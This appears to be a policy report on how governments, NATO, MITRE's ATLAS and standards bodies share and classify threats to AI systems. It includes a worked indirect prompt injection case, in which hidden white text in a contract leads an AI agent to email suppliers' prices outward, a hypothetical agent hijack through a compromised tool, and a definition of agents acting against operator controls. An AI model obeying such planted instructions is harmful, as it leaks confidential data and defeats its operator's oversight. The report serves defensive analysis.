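On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery didn't fit neatly into any of these hubs. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and left out the methods.

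| Who learned of it | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The discovery, from the companies | Before the public |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | That they should speed up their switch to newer cryptography | December 2 |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid | From a US briefing |
| The public | That weaknesses exist, but not where | December 5 |

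The December 2 warning came from the National Security Agency, which urged those operators to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum standards, which use newer cryptography designed to resist future quantum computers. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards. So the agency could tell operators what to do without revealing which of their current algorithms had a problem.

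The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the weaknesses concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat to the public. Its confirmation was valuable because outsiders couldn't check the companies' statement themselves. But it came from an ally that had relied on a US briefing, so it was less independent than a review by academic cryptographers would have been.

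Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in live use, so other researchers could study the details at little risk to the public. The algorithms in the December case were in use, and publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced those algorithms.

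A weak algorithm is also much harder to repair than a mistake in one program, which is what GOLD EAGLE usually handles and which users can fix by installing a patch. Thousands of organisations may have built the algorithm into browsers, bank cards and industrial equipment, and each has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, so even two rich technology companies expected to need months. Meanwhile, anyone can record encrypted messages today and try to read them later.

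Secrecy will protect users only for a limited time. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could do the same, and an unfriendly government with a strong model wouldn't announce it. Details also emerge gradually. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. This reassured people who rely on the standard, but it also helped attackers narrow their search. Withholding the details for now was still the right choice because organisations could start the switch without them.

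The partial announcement also caused problems. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the public didn't know which algorithms were weak. Security staff at a small bank knew they should hurry but, without that information, couldn't tell which of their systems to change first. Officials could help without revealing the weakness by publishing an order of priority for replacing old systems, based on how sensitive the data is and how long it must stay secret.

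### Who gets to make the call

Anthropic and OpenAI could take an urgent discovery directly to the US government and expect it to listen. A small company or a university student might not know whom to contact and might wait weeks for someone to take the claim seriously. Companies with good contacts may also hear about threats earlier, which gives them more time to protect themselves and perhaps a commercial advantage.

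The June order does little to settle who deserves this access. It provides for "trusted partners", but the Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no established criteria for that status, so nobody can properly assess who is eligible. The federation recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner would do. Pompilio mentions Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the order, titled *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Favoured access is an old worry in this field. In 2003, NGSS cut ties with CERT/CC, which is now central to GOLD EAGLE.

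Defenders of personal channels can reply that these channels are fast and secret. Officials who learn of a broken algorithm shouldn't have to invite every software company to a meeting, because each additional person makes a leak more likely and most couldn't help. People who already know each other also spend less time checking that a caller is genuine. This is a good argument in the case of the December discovery, although outsiders can't measure how fast the channel was without knowing when the companies first told the government.

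But the events of June show that a fast decision can be a poor one. On June 12 the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Access returned on June 30. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" because the two sides had no standard process or shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along. Acting quickly didn't help the government and Anthropic agree on how serious the problem was.

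Officials can get most of the speed without the favouritism by agreeing in advance whom to call, what evidence to bring and who will check it, and by publishing those rules. VINCE already lets anyone report a flaw, so a student's discovery could start there and move to a small cleared group if it proved serious enough. Once the danger had passed, officials could also publish which companies they had warned early and when. This would let smaller companies see whether the government had left them out, without delaying any warnings.

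## What military and NATO partnerships add and complicate

Armed forces use AI that private companies built, so they need much of the same threat knowledge as banks and hospitals. They can also learn things that most companies can't, such as how an image-recognition system performs when an enemy is trying to fool it. NATO has had a group studying threats to AI systems since March 2023, and two MITRE researchers led it in its first year. The group's aims and timetable are public, but almost none of its findings are.

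### How a NATO exploratory team works

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) coordinates research that member countries staff and fund. According to NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024), 343 activities were under way at the start of that year. Seven committees manage them, and the Information Systems Technology (IST) Panel covers much of the work on AI.

An exploratory team begins as a proposal to one of these committees, which meet twice a year. At the meeting, each country says whether it would commit people, and the members must then approve the proposal unanimously. If the team finds within its year that the subject merits more work, it can propose a research task group, which lasts up to three years and ends with a published report. A task group also needs approval from the STO's governing board, which it gets if no country objects within two weeks.

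Sources differ on how many countries must back an exploratory team. Trifiletti puts the minimum at two, while the STO describes its rules as requiring four for every activity. The minimum of four may apply only to larger projects, since the STO doesn't formally count exploratory teams among its technical teams.

A successful task group can save countries from solving the same problem separately. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2023* (2023) describes a country whose military vehicles kept getting stuck on difficult ground. When it raised the problem, it learned that 14 others were already working on it or planning to. Fifty-three scientists and engineers then spent three years building a shared model that predicts how a vehicle will cope with a given terrain. Similar duplication could easily happen in AI security, where several armies may be studying the same attack without knowing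 it.

NATO members don't contribute equally, however. According to the STO's 2023 figures, the United States, Britain and Germany supplied about 46% of the participants from NATO countries, while Iceland, Montenegro and North Macedonia supplied none. A NATO finding may therefore reflect the experience of a few large members.

### The team on threats to AI

In 2022 Tien Pham, a MITRE researcher who sits on the IST Panel, helped propose two exploratory teams. One, led by his colleagues Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras, would study how NATO could adopt AI faster. The other, led by Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville, also of MITRE, would study threats to the AI systems that allies use together. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed one or both proposals, but it isn't clear how many backed the security team. Both teams started work in Paris in March 2023.

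Liaghati told DefenseScoop that her team was being built around the organisations already involved in ATLAS. The team adapted attacks on companies and governments to the ways NATO uses AI, to show officials what could happen to their own systems. Liaghati used the Shanghai tax fraud to illustrate ATLAS's approach. In a military version, an intruder might use a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check for a defence ministry's network. People from governments, armed forces and companies met often on Zoom and at least twice a year in person.

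One early priority was to improve the sharing of threat intelligence across the alliance and between large companies. Liaghati said the team was developing a protected way to do this for both NATO and the ATLAS community. The need was real, since executives had told her they couldn't warn their counterparts at rival companies. But a team built around an existing sharing project was likely to conclude that people should share more, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than the same one from outsiders would be.

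NATO planned to use both teams' findings in the 2023 update of its AI strategy. It published a revised strategy in July 2024, which it says aims to speed up AI adoption and help allies' systems work together. No public evidence shows whether the security team influenced the revision.

### What came after the first year

The exploratory team led to a NATO task group, which Liaghati and Baker reported in October 2024 had launched in May. The group planned to use ATLAS, share threat intelligence and vulnerabilities, develop example use cases, build defences, and organise red-team exercises. Sharing was still among its plans more than a year after the exploratory team had called for it, so NATO had presumably not solved the problem.

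The task group is probably IST-215, "AI Assurance & Security", whose title and starting year match. If so, it should run until 2027, according to the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's undated list of the panel's work, *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*. The list also includes another task group on attacks against machine learning and a planned meeting on weaknesses in military AI.

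| NATO activity | Type | Dates | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST-ET-125, threats to coalition AI systems | Exploratory team | From 2023, for about a year | Leaders, aims and an early priority |
| IST-215, AI assurance and security | Task group | 2024–2027 | Title, dates and, if it is MITRE's group, its aims |
| IST-221, defence against attacks on machine learning | Task group | 2024–2027 | Title and dates |
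| IST-210, AI security for military systems | Symposium | October 2025 | Place, and plans for a journal issue |
| IST-241, AI vulnerabilities in military applications | Specialists' meeting | 2026–2027 | Title and dates |

The IST-210 symposium took place in McLean, Virginia. Its organisers invited expanded versions of selected papers for a special issue of the NATO S&T Journal, which will be free to read. The guest editors come from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Canadian and Dutch defence research bodies, a British university and a consultancy. The consultant, Diane Kotras, had helped lead the other exploratory team. The journal's call for papers doesn't name the selected papers or describe their findings, so it isn't clear what the issue will contain or whether any of it comes from MITRE's group.

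The journal planned to publish the issue in autumn 2026, about a year after the symposium. That is normal for a research journal but too slow for urgent warnings about AI products. MITRE, by contrast, published its OpenClaw investigation within about two weeks of the first case it covered. The journal is better suited to work that stays useful for longer, such as methods for testing defences.

It isn't clear whether any NATO finding entered ATLAS. The best candidate is MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme. MITRE stores the reports in a protected database under a data-sharing agreement, which resembles the protected channel that Liaghati described in 2023. Liaghati and Manville also presented the scheme with Colter and colleagues in 2024. The NATO team may well have influenced this design, but MITRE was already sharing incidents with ATLAS users, so the idea could have come from those users.

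There is even less evidence of a NATO contribution to the catalogue itself. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) thanks only companies for contributing to the April 2026 updates. No public document links a particular ATLAS technique, mitigation or case study to the NATO group. Public documents also don't show which countries joined the task group or whether its members have exchanged information about any incidents. The group's final report may answer some of these questions after 2027, if NATO publishes it.

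### The Air Force, the NSA and Britain's laboratory

Outside NATO, defence and intelligence bodies have their own AI partnerships, some of which publish much more. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up an AI Accelerator in 2019 and renewed it for five years in May 2024. By then its researchers had published nearly 500 papers, with more than 8,000 citations, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Accelerating Into the Future* (2024). Air Force personnel work inside the project teams. The military uses some of the results, including a prototype that helped four flying squadrons with scheduling.

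Most of that work concerns how to build useful AI, not how people attack it. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's examples include navigation by the Earth's magnetic field and software that analyses military chat messages. The 500 papers are therefore a sign of openness, not a measure of how much the Accelerator shares about threats. Its account of its history and aims doesn't mention ATLAS. MITRE's staff can use its papers as they would any public research, but that doesn't make the Accelerator a partner.

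In September 2023, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced its AI Security Center, which sits within the part of the agency that works with private companies, including defence contractors. The centre's public work has mainly been security guidance issued with agencies from other countries. The NSA also advised on the creation of GOLD EAGLE. What the centre tells companies privately may be more specific and useful, but outsiders can't judge it.

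Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, at a NATO cyber defence conference in London, with £8.22 million of initial government funding. The partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute. LASR's university researchers can publish papers, and its intelligence staff can compare the researchers' work with secret information. LASR is not a NATO programme, and neither it nor the NSA's centre has a documented role in running ATLAS.

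| Partnership | What it shares openly | Documented role in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| NATO task group | Aims and timetable | Plans to use ATLAS; no known contribution to it |
| Air Force and MIT | Nearly 500 papers by May 2024, mostly on building AI | None known |
| NSA AI Security Center | Security guidance | None known |
| LASR | Academic research | None known |

### What armed forces can add

In a 2022 article on threats to NATO missions, Elie Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US military academy West Point, argued that an army can't rely on attacks on image recognition staying rare, because its enemies have the time and resources to design each one with care. Civilians might hope that the work involved will keep such attacks rare. Commanders also most want to use AI in areas that an enemy controls, where it is too dangerous to send soldiers, but there the enemy can arrange much of what the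 AI sees.

Mistakes also have greater consequences in military use. Alhajjar's examples include an autonomous weapon that takes friendly vehicles for hostile ones, and a system that identifies a fighter jet as a bird. Sharing cases like these could help civilian users too. Delivery drones, for example, may use similar vision models, so an attack that causes such mistakes might also work on them.

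Test ranges could help separate serious threats from attacks that work only in the laboratory. A pattern that fools an image-recognition model indoors may fail when the light changes or the camera moves. NATO task groups can organise field trials, so a group could mount the same model on a vehicle and measure the distance at which the pattern stops working. MITRE could then change the technique's label in ATLAS from "feasible" to "demonstrated". No public evidence shows that the NATO group has run such a trial.

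Intelligence could be the most valuable contribution, because so many ATLAS case studies come from researchers. An agency might know that a foreign state has begun to poison training data, even if no victim has noticed. Confirming only that a state was using the technique would give security teams a better reason to prepare for it. But the state might realise that it was being watched and change its methods, so the agency would have to decide whether the warning was worth that risk.

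### Secrecy and limits on release

Much military research never becomes public. According to VTUSP (2024), a Czech defence research institute, the labels on proposed STO activities range from "Public Release" through "NATO Unclassified" to "Restricted", "Confidential" and "Secret". The last three require a security clearance. "Unclassified" differs from "Public Release", so even a document that contains no secrets may not be cleared for publication. The boundary is looser in practice, since Turkey's defence ministry has posted its list of IST activities online, still labelled "NATO Unclassified".

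A navy might discover on a test range that a painted pattern stops a drone from recognising patrol boats. The general method is already public, but the navy will want to hide which model failed, in what light and at what distance, because an enemy could use those details. Other users of the model need some of the same details to know whether their own systems are at risk. If the navy keeps everything secret, ATLAS may continue to label the technique "feasible" after the navy has shown that it works. The public catalogue could therefore understate the threats that armed forces know most about.

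When several countries contribute to a report, all of them may have to agree before anyone publishes it. Under NATO's security rules, whoever supplied classified information decides whether it may be shared further. If a report uses evidence from ten countries, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving its release, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The editors could drop the evidence of any country that refuses, but the report might then lose its best example. Contributors to the symposium face a simpler version of this problem, since each has to clear a paper with their own institution or government before the journal can publish it.

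NATO also decides for each activity which outsiders may take part. In 2023 the STO opened a workshop on cloud security to several groups of partner countries and to Singapore, but limited a meeting on a new type of wireless communication to its closest partners. According to MITRE's summary of a November 2024 talk by Liaghati, the task group on AI was open to those close partners, including Australia. A Brazilian bank can read all of ATLAS, but if NATO's group discovers a new attack on the bank's software, the bank may not learn of it until someone else finds it.

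### When information flows only one way

NATO's members can download ATLAS and read everything that companies have contributed, but companies can't see what the members discuss among themselves. NATO's Data and AI Review Board similarly draws on practice in companies, universities and civil society to write guidance on responsible AI, which it turns into toolkits for NATO and any allies that want them. NATO might still publish the toolkits, but the outside contributors have no promise of getting anything back.

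A case from ordinary software shows how much harm withholding a flaw can do. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years to break into foreign computers. It warned Microsoft only after someone stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. In May 2017, criminals used that tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England, many of which hadn't installed Microsoft's two-month-old patch. An agency that both attacks and defends computers will sometimes want to keep an AI weakness for its own use, so a developer can't assume it will share everything it knows.

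Keeping a flaw secret is hard to defend when hospitals depend on the software, as they may soon depend on the most popular AI models. The agency could reply that it obtained valuable intelligence during those years, and that every country with a capable spy service keeps flaws secret too. Those are fair reasons to keep some flaws secret for a time, but weak ones when the software is this important.

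### Export rules

Military AI research can also fall under export controls, which restrict who may receive certain technical information. Under US law, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people are in the same American office. This complicates work at AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers.

BAE Systems, a defence contractor, had to get its slides on AI security checked before it could show them at an open conference. The slides discuss in general terms how attackers exploit the trust between parts of a machine, from its network down to its chips. Even so, they carry a public release approval and a reference number for the decision that they were not export controlled. A description of a specific attack on a weapon would probably need a much stricter review.

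US export rules mostly don't apply to public information. For defence research, publishing an approved entry in ATLAS may therefore be legally simpler than confidentially warning a company in another country. That is a problem for exchanges such as SAFE, which depend on confidential warnings. A contractor reporting a flaw there might need legal advice on whether the nationality of anyone with access restricts what it can share.

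### Trust outside the alliance

ATLAS has benefited from information that a military project might never have received. The Shanghai tax fraud case, for example, came from a team at China's Ant Group. In 2023, though, the STO's programme of work described China as challenging NATO's "interests, security and values". Chinese companies might reasonably hesitate to send evidence to MITRE if they think it will help a rival military. There is no sign that any company has stopped contributing for this reason, but outsiders might not notice if one had.

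Some people in Western companies also distrust military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. That dispute was about helping the military use AI, whereas a report to ATLAS helps everyone defend AI systems. In 2025 Google also dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Still, engineers who object to military work may be less willing to document an attack if they think armed forces will study it for offensive use.

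Other forums include countries that NATO leaves out. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published a poster from a RAND Europe study that Britain's foreign ministry supported. The study found that every military AI capability also gives an enemy something new to attack. All governments can discuss this finding without revealing a particular weakness. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held an off-the-record workshop for its study of how enemies might counter NATO's AI. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Neither forum is suitable for sharing the technical details of an attack that still works.

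The STO is restructuring its programme to connect research more closely to military operations, according to Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*. This could give the AI task group more realistic cases, but those cases are also more likely to be secret. NATO could keep some of the findings public by deciding at the start of each project which parts it will publish. A sensible rule would be to publish the general technique and any defence that works, and withhold the model, the location and the source. MITRE could then add the published findings to ATLAS, and contributors outside the alliance would have some evidence that armed forces share knowledge as well as receive it.

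## Joint guidance and competing vocabularies across borders

NATO publishes little of its work on AI security, but security agencies in many NATO countries issue joint public advice. They have agreed on broad principles fairly easily. Nobody has yet settled on common names for attacks, so a company describing an attack on its AI agent can choose between several catalogues whose labels don't match.

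### Who writes and signs joint guidance

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC led the work and developed the text with the US agency CISA, in cooperation with 21 other agencies and ministries, according to its *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The guidelines also list 17 companies and research institutes as contributors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They don't show who wrote or changed which passage, so an outsider can't tell how much influence a company or a smaller country had.

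The NCSC said the other countries' agencies would "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines, which in practice means lending their names and logos. This commits a country to very little, since it doesn't have to pass a law, inspect companies or share information about incidents. The agencies also disclaim liability for any harm from using the advice. Co-signing mainly helps companies that work in several of these countries, because they can follow one set of advice instead of 18.

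The agencies were firm that suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and should warn those users about any risk the suppliers can't remove. A bank could quote this when negotiating with its chatbot supplier, but couldn't use the guidelines to force the supplier to agree.

China and India did not sign, although both had joined a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain a few weeks earlier. It isn't clear whether the NCSC invited them. China's absence matters most, because people in other countries run Chinese open-weight models, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 break-in. Chinese developers can follow the guidelines, but their government hasn't asked them to.

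### Newer advice on AI agents

The newest joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), comes from a much smaller group. Six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published it on May 1, 2026. France, Germany, Japan and Singapore signed in 2023 but did not sign this one. A small group that already shares secrets can probably agree on a text faster, but its advice has less authority elsewhere.

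| Guidance | Date | Agencies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI system development | November 2023 | 23 | Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| Careful adoption of AI agents | May 2026 | 6 | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, United States |
| Incidents in training and testing agents | October 2026 | 3 | United States |

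The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and so gains the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

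The agencies' remedies include giving an agent the least access it needs and having a person approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences. This is sound advice, but the example doesn't show whether anyone has carried out such an attack. A security team would have to look for evidence of one in a catalogue of documented cases such as ATLAS.

The six agencies also wrote that ATLAS and a well-known list from OWASP, a security non-profit, focus on language models and may miss attacks that only affect agents. This was partly out of date, because ATLAS had added several techniques for attacking agents in September 2025. OWASP had also published a separate list for agents, which the agencies included in their further reading. The agencies were right that companies and governments need shared taxonomies, but they sorted the risks of agents under five new headings: privilege,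 design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Co-signers also publish their own editions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is dated July 21, almost 12 weeks after the original. The centre modified it in September. A company with offices in Sydney and Toronto therefore has to check whether its staff are reading the same advice.

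In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) again uses different terms, referring to "super intelligence" (SI) agents where the May guidance has "agentic AI". It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker's hidden instructions cause the same actions, it isn't a control incident. The distinction is useful for finding causes, but staff may not know at first whether there was an attacker, and would then have to start responding before they could decide which definition applied.

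### From British guidelines to a European standard

Governments can give voluntary advice more force by taking it to a standards body. Britain's technology department, DSIT, did this with the 2023 guidelines. It based a voluntary code of practice on them and planned from the start to submit the code to a global standards organisation, according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

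The code went to ETSI, one of three European standards organisations that the European Union recognises. ETSI first published a technical specification, then upgraded it to a European Standard, EN 304 223. For the upgrade, ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, which gathered comments from companies, governments and universities, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI (2026) announced the standard on January 14, about 26 months after the original guidelines.

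The ETSI standard has 13 principles covering five phases of an AI system's life. The 2023 guidelines had four phases, ending with operation and maintenance. The standard's fifth phase, "end of life", covers retiring a system. This is a sensible addition, since a discarded model may still contain information from its training data.

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is more useful to a buyer than the guidelines. A hospital can write it into a contract and have an auditor check whether the supplier meets its requirements. ETSI has also published a guide that applies the requirements to examples such as a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments.

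The standard remains voluntary, however. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a *harmonised* standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard gets this status when the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. On October 19, 2026, the European Commission announced such a reference for EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). ETSI says EN 304 223 can support the Act's cybersecurity rules, but the Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), links it to no EU directive or regulation. A developer that follows EN 304 223 can show that it took care, but probably can't rely on the standard as proof of compliance.

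Standards bodies can include companies whose governments didn't sign the original guidance. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including the Chinese technology company Huawei. ETSI has mapped the requirements to US and Singaporean guidance, so that a company following one document can see how much of another it already meets.

NATO's research journal and a standards process that takes more than two years both suit advice that changes slowly, such as keeping an inventory of models or limiting what a system can do. The standard covers indirect prompt injection, but defenders who want to know how attackers currently hide their instructions need a source that is updated more often.

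### Comparing incidents and test results

Countries that want to learn from each other's incidents also need to record them in the same way. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, approved the paper in December 2024. The OECD's policy database lists the framework as non-binding in its entry *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*.

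The OECD framework's criteria include whether the incident involved one model or several interacting models, and how much autonomy the system had. People reporting on behalf of the system's developer or user can also describe what their organisation did to stop the harm, according to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*. These details would help an investigator compare agent breaches in two countries. But the framework is only a common form, and someone still has to persuade companies to fill it in and governments to exchange the results.

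Countries may also adapt the framework to their own laws. This should make more of them willing to use it, but it could undermine the comparison. If two countries each used 20 of the 29 criteria, they might have only 11 in common. The OECD could prevent this by asking every country to keep the same small core of criteria and letting each add to it.

The OECD also uses "incident" much more broadly than a security team would. Its introduction to the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, opens with a woman who fell for a scam involving a fake Brad Pitt. Criminals used AI to deceive a person, but nobody attacked an AI system and no AI system breached anyone's security. A national total based on the framework would therefore be a poor measure of attacks on AI unless officials counted those attacks separately.

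Singapore's proposed pilot for reporting AI incidents across borders would start with shared categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Setting the categories first is right, because governments would otherwise have to reclassify their reports later. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but no one had set a timetable.

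Government AI institutes mostly exchange methods for testing models and the results of those tests. Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, without China or India. Members have tested the same models together to see whether they get the same results, and in 2025 they tested whether agents leak sensitive information. Such tests can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but they can't show how often attackers succeed against real companies.

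### Three catalogues of attacks

Some staff at these institutes also helped write the taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025. Vassilev and five co-authors came from NIST, the US and British AI institutes, Northeastern University and the technology company Cisco, so an official American document includes work by a foreign government and a private company. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary, with no legal force.

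The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life in which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals include violating a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Each type of attack has a number, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection.

ATLAS classifies each step an attacker takes, so a single intrusion usually has several labels. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, instead publishes lists of the ten risks it considers most important for software developers. Volunteers and companies contribute to these lists. One covers applications built on language models, and a newer one, dated 2026, covers AI agents. In June 2026, OWASP also released a framework that helps organisations judge whether their governance of agents has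 kept up with their use of them, according to *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026).

| Catalogue | What it classifies | Who maintains it | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Steps in an attack | MITRE, with outside contributors | Security analysts |
| NIST taxonomy | Types of attack, by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge | NIST, with outside authors | Researchers and people who write standards |
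| OWASP's two lists | The ten main risks in language-model applications, and the ten main risks in agents | OWASP, with volunteers and companies | Software developers |

### Labelling one attack in all three

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to summarise contracts from its suppliers. One supplier's contract contains an instruction in white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't see. It tells the agent to email other suppliers' prices to an outside address. The agent can read every contract and send email, so it follows the instruction.

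| Part of the attack | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier disguises the instructions | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| The agent obeys them | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | Prompt Injection (LLM01); Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| The agent emails the prices | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Privacy compromise | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02); Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
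| The agent had more access than it needed | No technique, because this isn't something the attacker did | No separate entry | Excessive Agency (LLM06) |

The entries in the second row match most closely. ATLAS and NIST both have an entry for instructions that reach a model through outside content, and an analyst could swap one identifier for the other with little loss of meaning. OWASP's language-model list has a single entry for prompt injection, which also covers users who type malicious instructions themselves. Its list for agents has an even broader entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", which includes other ways an attacker can redirect an agent.

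This difference becomes a problem when someone combines reports. Suppose three companies each record ten prompt injections. The first uses ATLAS and labels six as indirect, the second uses NIST's taxonomy and labels seven as indirect, and the third uses OWASP's LLM01 for all ten. An exchange that received only these labels would know that between 13 and 23 of the 30 attacks were indirect, which could be a minority or more than three quarters. The true share would affect whether members should concentrate on checking documents or watching users.

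The harm an attack causes is harder to translate. NIST lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and gives it the same number, NISTAML.015, in all three. If the white text had told the agent to alter a price in its summary, the attack would have violated integrity, but its number would have been the same. A report that gives only the number leaves out what the attacker achieved. ATLAS records that outcome as a later step with its own label.

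An incident report written only in ATLAS's terms could also be incomplete, describing the supplier's actions accurately but omitting the manufacturer's own mistake. The manufacturer let an agent that reads outsiders' documents send email to strangers, and it could have prevented the theft by not doing so. OWASP calls this mistake Excessive Agency. In ATLAS, limiting the agent's permissions can appear as a mitigation, but the mistake itself isn't an attacker's technique.

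None of these labels identifies the model, the software around it or its settings, so the manufacturer would also have to describe those in ordinary words. Another company would need these details to find out whether it was exposed.

### Are so many catalogues worth the trouble?

Someone has to maintain the translations between catalogues. OWASP's two lists, ETSI's standard, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy make five catalogues, and linking every pair would take 10 mappings. Each new release can make some of those mappings wrong, and ATLAS now has releases every month. Using one of the five as a central catalogue would take only four mappings, but anything it couldn't express would be lost. For example, translating OWASP's Excessive Agency into ATLAS and back might produce only a mitigation.

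Overlap also takes money and attention. A small software company may have to show one customer that it has dealt with OWASP's risks, another that it meets the ETSI standard, and a third that it can detect ATLAS techniques. It would have to document much of the same work three times. The Five Eyes agencies argued in May that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, partly because AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT. That is a good reason not to create another catalogue without a clear need.

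There are good reasons to keep the existing catalogues, though. A developer with a week to review an application can work through ten risks, but not the more than one hundred techniques in ATLAS. An analyst investigating a break-in needs those techniques, because the term "prompt injection" doesn't describe what the intruder did next. A researcher comparing defences needs to know how much access an attacker had, which the NIST taxonomy covers. A single catalogue for all three would probably be too long for the developer and too vague for the analyst.

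Separate editors can also notice different things. If Zenity had waited for ATLAS instead of publishing its own matrix, the techniques it later helped add to ATLAS might have taken longer to appear there. Such competition is useful as long as the results eventually reach the catalogues people rely on.

The case for variety is much weaker for incident reports, because nobody can count or compare incidents if every company describes them differently. An exchange such as SAFE should therefore choose one set of attack labels and require all its members to use it. ATLAS looks like the best choice, since it can describe an attack step by step and its numbers already work in security software. It is also easier to translate a detailed label into a general one than the reverse. An analyst can file "indirect prompt injection" under OWASP's LLM01, but can't tell from "LLM01" alone whether the instructions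 came from a document or from the user. The exchange would need to add fields for the agent's permissions and for breaches without an attacker, which ATLAS doesn't cover. Members could still use OWASP's lists to train their developers.
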